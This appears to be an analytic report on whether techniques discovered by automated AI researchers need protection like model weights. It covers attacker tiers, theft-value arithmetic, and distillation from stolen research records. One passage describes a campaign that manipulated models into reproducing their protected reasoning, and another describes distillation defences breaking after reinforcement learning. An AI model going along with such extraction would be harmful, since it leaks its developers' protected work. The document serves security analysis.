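# Whether discoveries made by automated AI researchers need the same protection as model weights

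## What model weights, algorithmic insights and automated AI researchers are

A company that builds advanced AI models has two kinds of secrets: the finished models and the knowledge of how to make them. Each finished model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called its model weights, and work on AI security has mostly focused on guarding that file. The knowledge consists of techniques, methods and design know-how, and a single piece of it is called an algorithmic insight. People used to produce nearly all of these insights, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research. Companies and governments therefore have to decide whether the techniques that AI systems discover need the same protection as the weights.

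### Model weights

A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through billions of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do. They start out random. During training, the developer uses thousands of specialised chips to run enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, measure how far the output is from the target, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. When training ends, the developer saves the final weights to a file. A copy of the file works exactly as well as the original, and anyone with a copy, suitable chips and fairly ordinary software can run the model immediately.

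In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo explains why security work began with model weights. He directs a research centre at RAND, an American nonprofit, and was the lead author of its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A modern model needs computing power (compute), data and algorithms, all of which are expensive, and Nevo argues that the weights combine all three. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to develop it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost an estimated 78 million dollars to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly 200 million, before counting talent and infrastructure.

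Running the model is cheap by comparison. Nevo put the cost at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The developer's safeguards also stop working, because nobody monitors a copy on the thief's own machines and a little extra training removes the model's trained refusals. The thief may still have to work out the exact architecture (the layout of the network) and needs some expertise, which Nevo called "fairly small potatoes".

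How long a stolen model matters depends on what the defender fears. Nevo worried most about misuse, and a model that can help someone do something terrible stays dangerous after its maker has built a better one. In a race between companies or countries, a stolen model loses value as better ones are built, though Nevo thought it might still save the thief years of work.

### Algorithmic insights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as any new technique, method or piece of know-how that makes AI systems materially better, cheaper or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the bare idea and the working code. It excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own proprietary implementation. The report groups insights by the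 stage of a model's life at which they apply.

Training insights concern how to design the network, train it, and choose and clean the data. The best-known example is the transformer, a network design published in 2017 that lets a model relate each word in a passage to the others. Post-training insights improve a model after its main training run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Inference insights make a finished model run faster or perform better in use. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight with less numerical precision, so the model fits in less memory and costs less to run.

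Some insights can be explained aloud in a few sentences, while others, such as a complete custom training pipeline, take tens of thousands of lines of code. Unlike a weight file, an insight is rarely in one place. The same technique may exist in code, in a design document and in the memories of a dozen employees.

Researchers measure the combined effect of such insights as algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, each year, which they round to three. Over roughly the same period, the physical compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Effective compute is the product of the two, so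 a better technique can raise it as much as a large number of extra chips would. It grew roughly fifteenfold a year.

RAND's definition is based on what a technique does, regardless of who found it, so it covers techniques found by machines as well as those found by human teams. In this report, a discovery is an algorithmic insight or other research result that AI systems produced wholly or mainly on their own.

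### From an idea to a tested result

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments meant to improve AI, with little human help. In practice it is a language model working as an agent, which means that software lets the model write files, start programs, read their output and choose the next step. It often works for hours, and often many copies work in parallel.

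Suppose the aim is to make training cheaper without making the model worse. The agent reads the existing training code and the notes from earlier attempts, then proposes a change, perhaps to how fast the weights change as training goes on. It edits the code and starts a small training run, because a full-sized one would cost too much. It compares the result with an unmodified run and repeats the test to check whether any gain came from luck or a bug. Many ideas fail at this point, and the agent notes the failure and tries a variant. An idea that works is tested in larger runs, since a change that helps a small model may not help a big one. Eventually somebody decides whether to use it in the next model.

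All of this produces a research record of code, logs, failed experiments and the agents' written reasoning. The record is much larger than the final technique.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is an early documented case of automated AI research. The company announced the system in May 2025 as a coding agent in which language models write candidate programs, automated evaluators run and score them, and the better candidates seed the next round. It became known for finding new ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), the most basic and most time-consuming operation in training and running neural networks. By July 2026 Google was selling the system to its cloud customers. *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线* (钟, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the launch, describes how customers use it. The developer marks a stretch of code and sets limits, such as a maximum delay or a memory cap. The system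 then runs many searches in parallel and returns faster code within hours. For a large training job, that can cut the computing bill without changing the model's design.

Google published a more measurable example, *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which describes agents that write kernels for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, directly on the chip. Writing a fast one normally takes an engineer who knows the hardware deeply. The agents draft a kernel, pass it to the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions), and use the compiler's feedback to fix the draft and speed it up. They can work with an engineer, work autonomously, or run a wider search over many versions.

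*Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports that MaxKernel's versions of eight production kernels ran 2.32 times as fast as the human-written versions. That figure is a geometric mean, the eighth root of the eight speed-ups multiplied together, which limits the effect of any single very large speed-up. On a broader suite of fifty tasks, the speed-up was 1.58 times.

Making a kernel 2.32 times as fast speeds up a whole training run by less than that, because the kernel takes up only part of the running time. If its share is f, the whole run becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f / 2.32) times as fast, which is about 1.2 when f is 30 per cent. Getting a fifth more output from the same chips is still very valuable when the chips cost billions.

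Somebody might want to steal either the fast kernels or the system that produces them. Google has published the system, MaxKernel, in a public code repository.

### How far the automation has got

Kernel writing suits automated systems because a computer can check whether a kernel's output is correct and measure how fast it runs. The main dispute is over how much of AI research can be scored the same way.

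METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. It calls this the time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart had shown the time horizon doubling every four months. The November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that gains continued on tasks with checkable answers and that METR found some abilities still improving exponentially.

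Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports. This failure matters because designing good tests is a large part of research. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The companies report the same unevenness. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

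*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher's agents used more than 600 dollars of computing a day (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's figures from November are more sobering. Without human help, agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

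Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the benchmarks mislead. Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests give task lengths 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times longer than those Google sees. The objection has force against forecasts of when machines will do research unaided, but less on the question of protection. An agent that fails half the time can still produce many usable results if it is cheap to run again and somebody can tell the good results from the bad.

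The quantity to watch is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster algorithmic efficiency improves because AI systems do the research. The nearest public estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on wide access to internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate: capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts that guess into a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI. This figure covers model capability overall, so it only approximates the research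 speed-up.

Outsiders can do little to check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its reason was that these confidential details could help rival companies move faster. So at least one leading company already treats facts about its research as useful to rivals.

No one has fully automated AI research. For now, people mostly choose the questions, and AI systems do a growing share of the work of answering them. Lifland and colleagues set the threshold for a "superhuman AI researcher" at roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They expect AI to reach that threshold in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

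### Attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorted attackers into five numbered classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. A weight security level (WSL) is the protection needed to stop the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes and added a matching scale of insight security levels (ISL).

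| Class | Attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Matching levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | WSL1, ISL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | WSL2, ISL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | WSL3, ISL3 |
| OC4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year | $10 million | WSL4, ISL4 |
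| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | WSL5, ISL5 |

Insiders belong in OC3 because their access makes up for having far less money than the other attackers in that category. RAND makes a weaker claim for level 5 than for the lower levels. It expects level 1 to stop an amateur, but says only that one could plausibly claim level 5 would stop most top-priority state operations.

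Each insight level includes the measures from the weight level with the same number and adds more. The levels range from ordinary good practice at ISL1 to isolated facilities at the top. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calibrated the scale using the judgments of twenty experts, whom they consulted around a workshop in May 2025. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve that same month, so the experts were thinking about laboratories where people still did most of the research.

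A company can aim for different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that pursues WSL4 for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its insights, because it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights. That is a sensible saving if most of the value lies in the weights. But if agents produce new techniques every day, a thief might get most of the benefit by stealing only the discoveries.

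## Working out what a thief gains from the discoveries alone

A thief who copies a weight file can use it the same day. The thief can run the model and adapt it with a little further training, without doing any research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this immediate capability. An algorithmic insight gives the thief nothing until somebody builds it into a model, but it can then be reused in later models and on different hardware. RAND calls this a "generative advantage" and concludes that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model.

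RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers published the core techniques in 2017. A rival that had learned them earlier could have made every language model it trained much more useful and better behaved, though it would have had no new model to run. The gain would have carried over to each later generation, whereas a language model stolen in 2017 would be almost useless now.

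How much a thief gains from a stolen recipe depends largely on which models the thief can train, because using the recipe takes computing power, data and engineers. An amateur who steals weights can run the model if he can rent the chips, but he lacks the means to use a stolen recipe himself. He might sell it to somebody better equipped, and a laboratory that is weak in one area might use a single insight to fix that. But the thieves who could use a whole year's discoveries are mostly large AI companies and states, and the states are the attackers in RAND's classes OC4 and OC5. Fewer thieves therefore have reason to steal discoveries than weights, but many of those who do are very hard to stop.

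RAND did not try to measure the value of a stolen insight. A small calculation shows what that value depends on, though it cannot measure the value itself.

### Two companies over one year

If two companies own the same number of chips, the leader's advantage in effective compute is its algorithmic efficiency divided by the rival's.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. The leader starts the year at efficiency 3 and the rival at 1. Efficiency normally triples each year, so the rival starts one normal year behind. The leader's automated AI researchers speed up its research by a factor of 4, so it makes four normal years of progress in one. Its efficiency is multiplied by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, from 3 to 243. Without such help, the rival's efficiency triples from 1 to 3. After a year, the leader's advantage has grown from a factor of 3 to a factor of 243 / 3 = 81.

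The rival could steal from the leader in one of three ways. It could take all the leader's discoveries once, on the first day, which would raise the rival from 1 to 3. It could instead take the weights of the leader's research model once and use that model to speed up its own research. Or it could keep access to the leader's systems and receive every new discovery one month after the leader makes it.

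| What the rival steals | Rival's efficiency after a year | Leader's advantage | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 3 = 3 | 243 / 3 = 81 | 12 |
| All discoveries, once, at the start | 3 × 3 = 9 | 243 / 9 = 27 | 9 |
| Weights, once, giving a speed-up of 2 | 1 × 3² = 9 | 243 / 9 = 27 | 9 |
| Weights, once, giving the full speed-up of 4 | 1 × 3⁴ = 81 | 243 / 81 = 3 | 3 |
| All discoveries, continuously, one month late | 243 / 3^(4/12) ≈ 168 | 3^(4/12) ≈ 1.4 | 1 |

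The last column gives the rival's lag at the end of the year, measured as the time since the leader was at the rival's level. For the continuing theft, the lag is one month by construction. In one month the leader makes a twelfth of its four normal years of progress, so its efficiency grows by a factor of 3^(4/12), which is its entire advantage over the rival.

A single theft of discoveries closes the whole gap on the first day. After that the rival returns to its own pace, and the leader pulls ahead as fast as if the two had started level. Stolen weights don't change the rival's efficiency on the first day, but they speed up its progress, and the effect compounds. After one year, the leader's advantage is 27 over both the rival that stole discoveries once and the rival whose stolen weights gave a speed-up of 2. After two years, the leader's efficiency is 19,683, and its advantage is 729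 over the first rival and 243 over the second. Its advantage over the rival that receives every discovery a month late is still 1.4.

So a single theft of all the discoveries does less damage here than a good theft of weights, and lasting access to the discoveries does more damage than either. The damage therefore depends heavily on how long an intrusion lasts. If we ignore the one-month delay, and the leader throws the thief out after three months, leaving the rival to continue at the normal pace, the leader's advantage at the end of the year is about 12. With six months of access the advantage is about 5, and with nine months it is 2.3. Each extra month of access multiplies the rival's final efficiency by 3^(3/12), or about 1.3. A company that cannot keep every intruder out still gains a good deal by finding them early.

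### Changing the speed-up and the delay

The same steps work for any numbers. Write s for the leader's research speed-up, w for the speed-up the rival gets from stolen weights, and d for the delay in years. After one year the leader's advantage is

- 3^s with no theft
- 3^(s − 1) after one theft of all discoveries
- 3^(1 + s − w) after one theft of weights
- 3^(s × d) under continuing theft

| Leader's speed-up | No theft | Discoveries once | Weights once, full speed-up | Continuing, 1 month late | Continuing, 3 months late | Continuing, 6 months late |
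|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 4 | 81 | 27 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 729 | 243 | 3 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 27 |

The top row shows the case in which people do all the research. One complete theft of discoveries then lets the rival catch up and stay level, since both sides advance at the same pace afterward. (The figures for continuing theft in that row look worse for the rival only because the formula assumes it does no research of its own. A real rival would do some, so the figures for long delays overstate the leader's advantage.) Automation lowers the value of a single theft. At a speed-up of 4, the leader needs only three months to make as much progress as the thief took.

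Delay matters more as research gets faster. A three-month delay puts the rival behind by a factor of 1.3 when people do the research, and by a factor of 3 when the leader's speed-up is 4. In the second case, continuing to steal discoveries is no better for the rival than stealing weights that give it the full speed-up. The break-even delay is 12 / s months, where s is the leader's speed-up: six months at a speed-up of 2, three months at 4, and two months at 6. The rival gains more from stealing the discoveries unless the delay is longer than this and it can get the full speed-up out of the weights.

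That last condition is a demanding one, and so is the assumption that a discovery is usable as soon as it arrives.

### Chips, tests and transfer

The example's least realistic assumption is that everyone has the same number of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether poorer laboratories can compete with the leaders, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold gap in physical compute multiplies every advantage in the tables by ten. The rival with continuing access is then about 14 times behind in effective compute, and stealing techniques cannot remove the factor of ten.

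Techniques can offset a shortage of compute, though. RAND points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek also had the chips and engineers to use good techniques. Its often-quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

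A shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights, since automated researchers need chips to run on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and computing for experiments matter equally. In this model, labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 4 takes 16 times the labour. A rival with the same weights but only enough chips for a quarter as many agents would get 4 times the labour and so a speed-up of 2, which is one way to arrive at the lower figure in the example. With a tenth as many agents, the speed-up falls to about 1.3 and the leader's advantage is about 60, not much better for the rival than the 81 it faced without stealing anything.

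A thief who steals discoveries gets the results of research that someone else paid for. Epoch AI notes that most compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend more on experiments than on final training runs. It takes this as evidence that copying does not save followers enough to close a tenfold gap. But Epoch AI was writing about the ordinary spread of knowledge through gossip, researchers changing jobs, and attempts to reconstruct a method from public hints. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A thief with the working code, the settings and a log of what failed would have much less to reconstruct.

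A rival would still have to test the discovery. A change that helped the leader may interact badly with the rival's data or network design, so the rival has to repeat at least the small runs and probably a larger one. In the example, if testing adds two months to the one-month lag, the leader's advantage rises from 1.4 to 3. Epoch AI adds about three more months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps advancing. That full delay applies to a rival that copies from a finished product. A thief who takes a discovery the week it appears can start training at about the same time as the leader, who also has to train a new model before benefiting from it.

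Some discoveries will not transfer at all, and others will help a rival with fewer chips less than they help the leader. Epoch AI observes that innovations such as the transformer give larger efficiency gains in larger training runs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest resources might catch up with the leaders, allows for innovations specific to one firm's combination of models, hardware and agent software. The fast kernels that Google's agents write for its own TPUs are an example. If half of the leader's progress works only on its own systems, its 81-fold growth combines a 9-fold gain that the rival can copy with a 9-fold gain that it cannot. A rival that keeps stealing discoveries with a one-month delay then leaves the leader with an advantage of about 10.8-fold, before counting anything the rival works out for itself.

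That is a bigger change than tripling the delay, and the example probably depends most on its assumption about how far techniques transfer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a meaningful proprietary component in efficiency gains, which suggests that part of the leaders' efficiency is private, but a private technique can still transfer. Adapting a known technique to different hardware is also a well-defined engineering task with a checkable result, which is the kind of work agents do best. A rival with decent agents should therefore lose less in the transfer than a human team would have lost a few years ago.

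### How quickly stolen weights go stale

In the example, weights stolen on the first day give the thief a speed-up of 4 for the whole year. The leader's speed-up also stays at 4, although the leader will be training better research models in the meantime. In their November measurements, Kinniment and colleagues found the time horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so a year after a theft, the newest models could handle tasks about ten times as long as the stolen model can.

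Suppose the leader's speed-up rises steadily from 4 to 8 over the year. It averages 6, so the leader's efficiency grows 729-fold, to 2,187. A rival that stays at 4 with its stolen model reaches 81, so the leader's advantage is 27 instead of 3. If the rival keeps stealing discoveries with a one-month delay, the leader's advantage is only about 2, because the rival is never more than a month behind.

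The figure of 27 makes stealing the weights look somewhat less useful than it is. A thief with a speed-up of 4 would soon be training his own research models, which would speed him up further. The weight file may also reveal some of the techniques used to make it. The comparison also covers only a race between developers. A company that worries more about misuse could accept every number here and still decide to guard its weights first, because an old model stays dangerous.

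### How large the speed-up is

A research speed-up of 4 measures something different from the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's work at Anthropic. The 1.7 is the speed-up in overall capability, which depends on effective compute (physical compute multiplied by efficiency). Automated research accelerates only efficiency. As Cotra points out, if physical compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to speed up by more than effective compute does.

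The rates that RAND cites allow a rough conversion between research speed-up and overall progress, if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. In a normal year, physical compute grows 5-fold and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. At twice the normal pace, it would grow 15 × 15 = 225-fold in a year. Physical compute would still grow only 5-fold, so efficiency would have to grow 45-fold, or about 3^3.5. Doubling the pace of overall progress therefore takes a research speed-up of about 3.5. Cotra, with somewhat different assumptions, gets 2.5 to 3. Today's central estimate of a 1.7-fold overall acceleration converts to a research speed-up of 2.7. The illustrative speed-up of 4 converts to overall progress at 2.2 times the normal pace, which is above that estimate but within the range of 1.3 to 3 times that Mowshowitz reports from METR's assessment.

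The evidence behind these estimates is thin in places. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But its estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies, and 1.4 converts to a research speed-up of only about 2. At that speed-up, a single theft of all discoveries harms the leader as much as the best theft of weights. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

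Cotra goes further and infers that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones go. She notes that this is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. Such self-reports deserve little weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey Anthropic used in an earlier risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging this about themselves. Code output is also a poor measure of research gains. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a large rise in how much code Anthropic's researchers produce need not mean an equal rise in research, though some of his colleagues reject this view.

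People also disagree more deeply about where the speed-up is heading. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society in July 2025 to discuss it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways automation might develop, each of which would change the value of the two thefts.

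In the "explosion" model, AI takes over a growing share of research and each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers' productivity rises to 10 times the human level, then 100, then 1,000. The speed-up in the example would therefore keep rising, and at a speed-up of 12, a one-month delay already puts the rival behind by a factor of 3. Discoveries stolen in a single theft would be out of date in weeks, so a rival would need almost immediate access to new ones to keep up.

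In the "fizzle" model, automation grows in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next one, and capabilities level off early. The leader slows down, which lets the thief catch up. A single theft does the most lasting harm in this model because one stolen batch of discoveries could stay close to the best available for years, much as in the top row of the second table.

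In the "Amdahl's law" model, named after a rule in computing about systems in which only some parts get faster, the work that AI cannot do limits how fast research can go. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 times as fast. For research to go four times as fast, AI would have to take over at least three-quarters of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it. CSET's fourth, "expanding pie" model is similar, except that new tasks for people keep appearing as AI takes over the old ones.

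If either of these last two models is right, stolen weights are worth less even to a rival with enough chips, because the theft doesn't bring the leader's researchers, whose judgment is the scarce input. The discoveries already incorporate that judgment, so a rival with mediocre researchers would gain more from stealing the discoveries than from stealing the weights.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter soon, because each camp can explain away what it sees. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed clumsy software that somebody would soon fix. Lorica reports that METR's assessment, which came more than a year after the workshop, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though much of its evidence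 came from tasks with clear answers, where no one expected a bottleneck to appear first. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that the speed-up is now well above 1, but it is little help in predicting whether the figure will be 2 or 20 in two years.

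A company can act on the example without knowing that. For every speed-up from 2 to 6 in the table, continuing theft with a one-month delay leaves the rival closer than either single theft does. This result does not hold if most discoveries do not transfer, or if the delay is many months.

### The research record as training data

Besides taking the finished techniques, a rival can train its own research model on the stolen research record, which shows what the leader's agents tried, why they tried it and what happened.

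The simplest way is imitation, in which the rival picks out the runs that ended in a useful result and trains its model to produce the same reasoning and next steps. The record can also supply practice problems. The rival restores a project to its state on some past day, has its own model choose between two experiments, and checks the choice against the logged results without running either one. Failed experiments are as useful here as successful ones, since a model learning to choose needs examples of bad choices.

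Such material is hard to get honestly. Toner and colleagues note that the leading companies have a substantial advantage in collecting data on how frontier AI research works. They also say that realistic tests of research ability are difficult to build because the tests would probably need training code, datasets and records of past experiments, and the realistic versions of these are private. A stolen research record would contain most of this material.

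The best evidence that written reasoning is valuable for training comes from work on distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger one. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, discusses rivals who do this without permission. O’Shei (2026) describes its central experiment in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, giving some the stronger model's exact reasoning and others a high-level summary. After a little reinforcement learning (further training by trial and error), the students that had seen the exact reasoning did better.

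Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious copier would continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. When they did this, approximate reasoning obtained by simple means improved the student model as much as the full hidden reasoning that more sophisticated attacks extract. Both groups find that reasoning is worth taking, but they differ on whether the exact words matter. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, a company that locks up its agents' raw reasoning but shares detailed summaries freely has protected less than it thinks. Both experiments concern coding, security or general reasoning, so applying them to AI research is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

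The record of the agents' work probably contains enough text to distil a model. Epoch AI estimates that distilling the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. If a company has 100 researchers, each researcher's agents use $600 of computing a day (roughly the median at OpenAI this summer), and a million tokens cost $10, the agents process 6 billion tokens a day. Even if 90% of those tokens are old text being reread, the record passes 4 billion tokens of new text within a week.

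The student model itself is a tighter limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the result depends partly on how much output the copier obtains and partly on the compute available for training. The student's size also matters. On a benchmark of very hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while distilled students with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) scored 62.1 and 33.8 per cent respectively. Epoch AI says distillation alone is unlikely to produce broad reasoning ability, so the rival would still have to build training environments and do its own reinforcement learning. A research record would help with the environments, but the rival would have to supply a capable model and the chips.

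Some people are already trying to collect AI models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an operation that began by early July and manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning. In October the security firm Xint disclosed a separate flaw that exposed raw reasoning (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Neither case required access to the weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) states the commercial worry in its title. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes more generally that distillation bypasses the insider-threat programmes and cybersecurity that companies have built to protect their weight files. An internal research record would be more valuable to a thief than anything a customer can extract,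 because it links the reasoning to the results of real experiments.

In the two-company example, this second use makes a theft of discoveries more like a theft of weights. Suppose the rival steals the whole record once, and training on it gives the rival's own research model a speed-up of 2. The discoveries raise the rival's efficiency from 1 to 3 on the first day, and the speed-up then multiplies that by 3² = 9 over the year, to 27. The leader's advantage is then 243 / 27 = 9, compared with 27 if the rival had taken only the finished techniques. A real rival would lose some months to training first. But if it also kept its access, its improved agents could take over testing and adapting each new discovery, which would shorten the delay that the leader's remaining advantage depends on.

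## Estimating how long a secret technique keeps its value

A technique is worth stealing only while the rival lacks it and has nothing better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period the insight's shelf life. It can end when a better technique replaces the old one or when somebody else finds the same technique independently. The two-company example left shelf life out, so every stolen technique kept its full value to the thief. RAND expects some innovations to give an advantage for only weeks and others to stay uniquely valuable for years, but it doesn't estimate how common either case is. Nobody seems to have measured shelf lives directly, but several studies measure things that limit them.

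### How much private methods contribute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates how much of a model's performance comes from methods that only its developer has. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers fitted a regression to each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The regression splits each score into parts that depend on compute, the release period (which captures techniques the whole field shares) and the developer (the "secret sauce"), plus a remainder specific to the model.

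The regression can also be used to express each part as an equivalent amount of compute. It uses the log-odds of a score, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. Multiplying training compute by ten raises the log-odds by 0.79. If the log-odds for a developer's models are 0.28 higher than for those of a typical small developer with the same compute and release period, its methods have the same effect as multiplying its training compute by 10^(0.28 / 0.79), or about 2.3.

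Across all the models, developer effects explain 14 to 18 per cent of the differences in performance. Among the best models of the time, compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top late model in the data, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top early one. Shared progress over the period contributed a factor of 7.5, and the difference between the two companies' private methods contributed a factor of a little over 2.

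Private methods matter far more below the frontier. The researchers also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, modest score. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold in about two years, and private and shared methods contributed about equally.

A rival short of compute can't train the largest models, so its realistic aim is to reach a level that the leader has already passed. At that level, good methods can replace a lot of chips. Stolen techniques should therefore help such a rival catch up much more than they help it overtake the leader. Somebody who wants a model for a dangerous purpose also needs only a fixed level of ability, not the best model in the world.

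These numbers have several limitations. The developer effect includes engineering skill and good datasets as well as techniques, and a thief can't copy skill. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose secrets are among the most likely targets, the estimates in the main regression are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The compute figures for large proprietary models are outsiders' guesses. DeepSeek comes out lowest of the ten named developers, despite being famous for its efficiency. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Finally, the regression gives each developer a single effect for the whole period, so it can't show whether a developer had one secret that lasted two years or a series of secrets that each lasted two months.

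### What it costs to find a technique

If rivals need few resources to find a technique themselves, keeping it secret gains little time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in the experiments and the capacity of the hardware that ran them.

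About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than a single server with eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that were standard in AI training at the time. About half also needed no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The researchers who invented the transformer used hardware with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. A quarter of the innovations took negligible computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only a short test, though sometimes on many chips at once.

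Barnett concludes that limits on compute, including American export controls on chips, are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much in rival countries. By the same reasoning, a well-staffed rival could rediscover many secret techniques with modest equipment, so those techniques should lose their value quickly.

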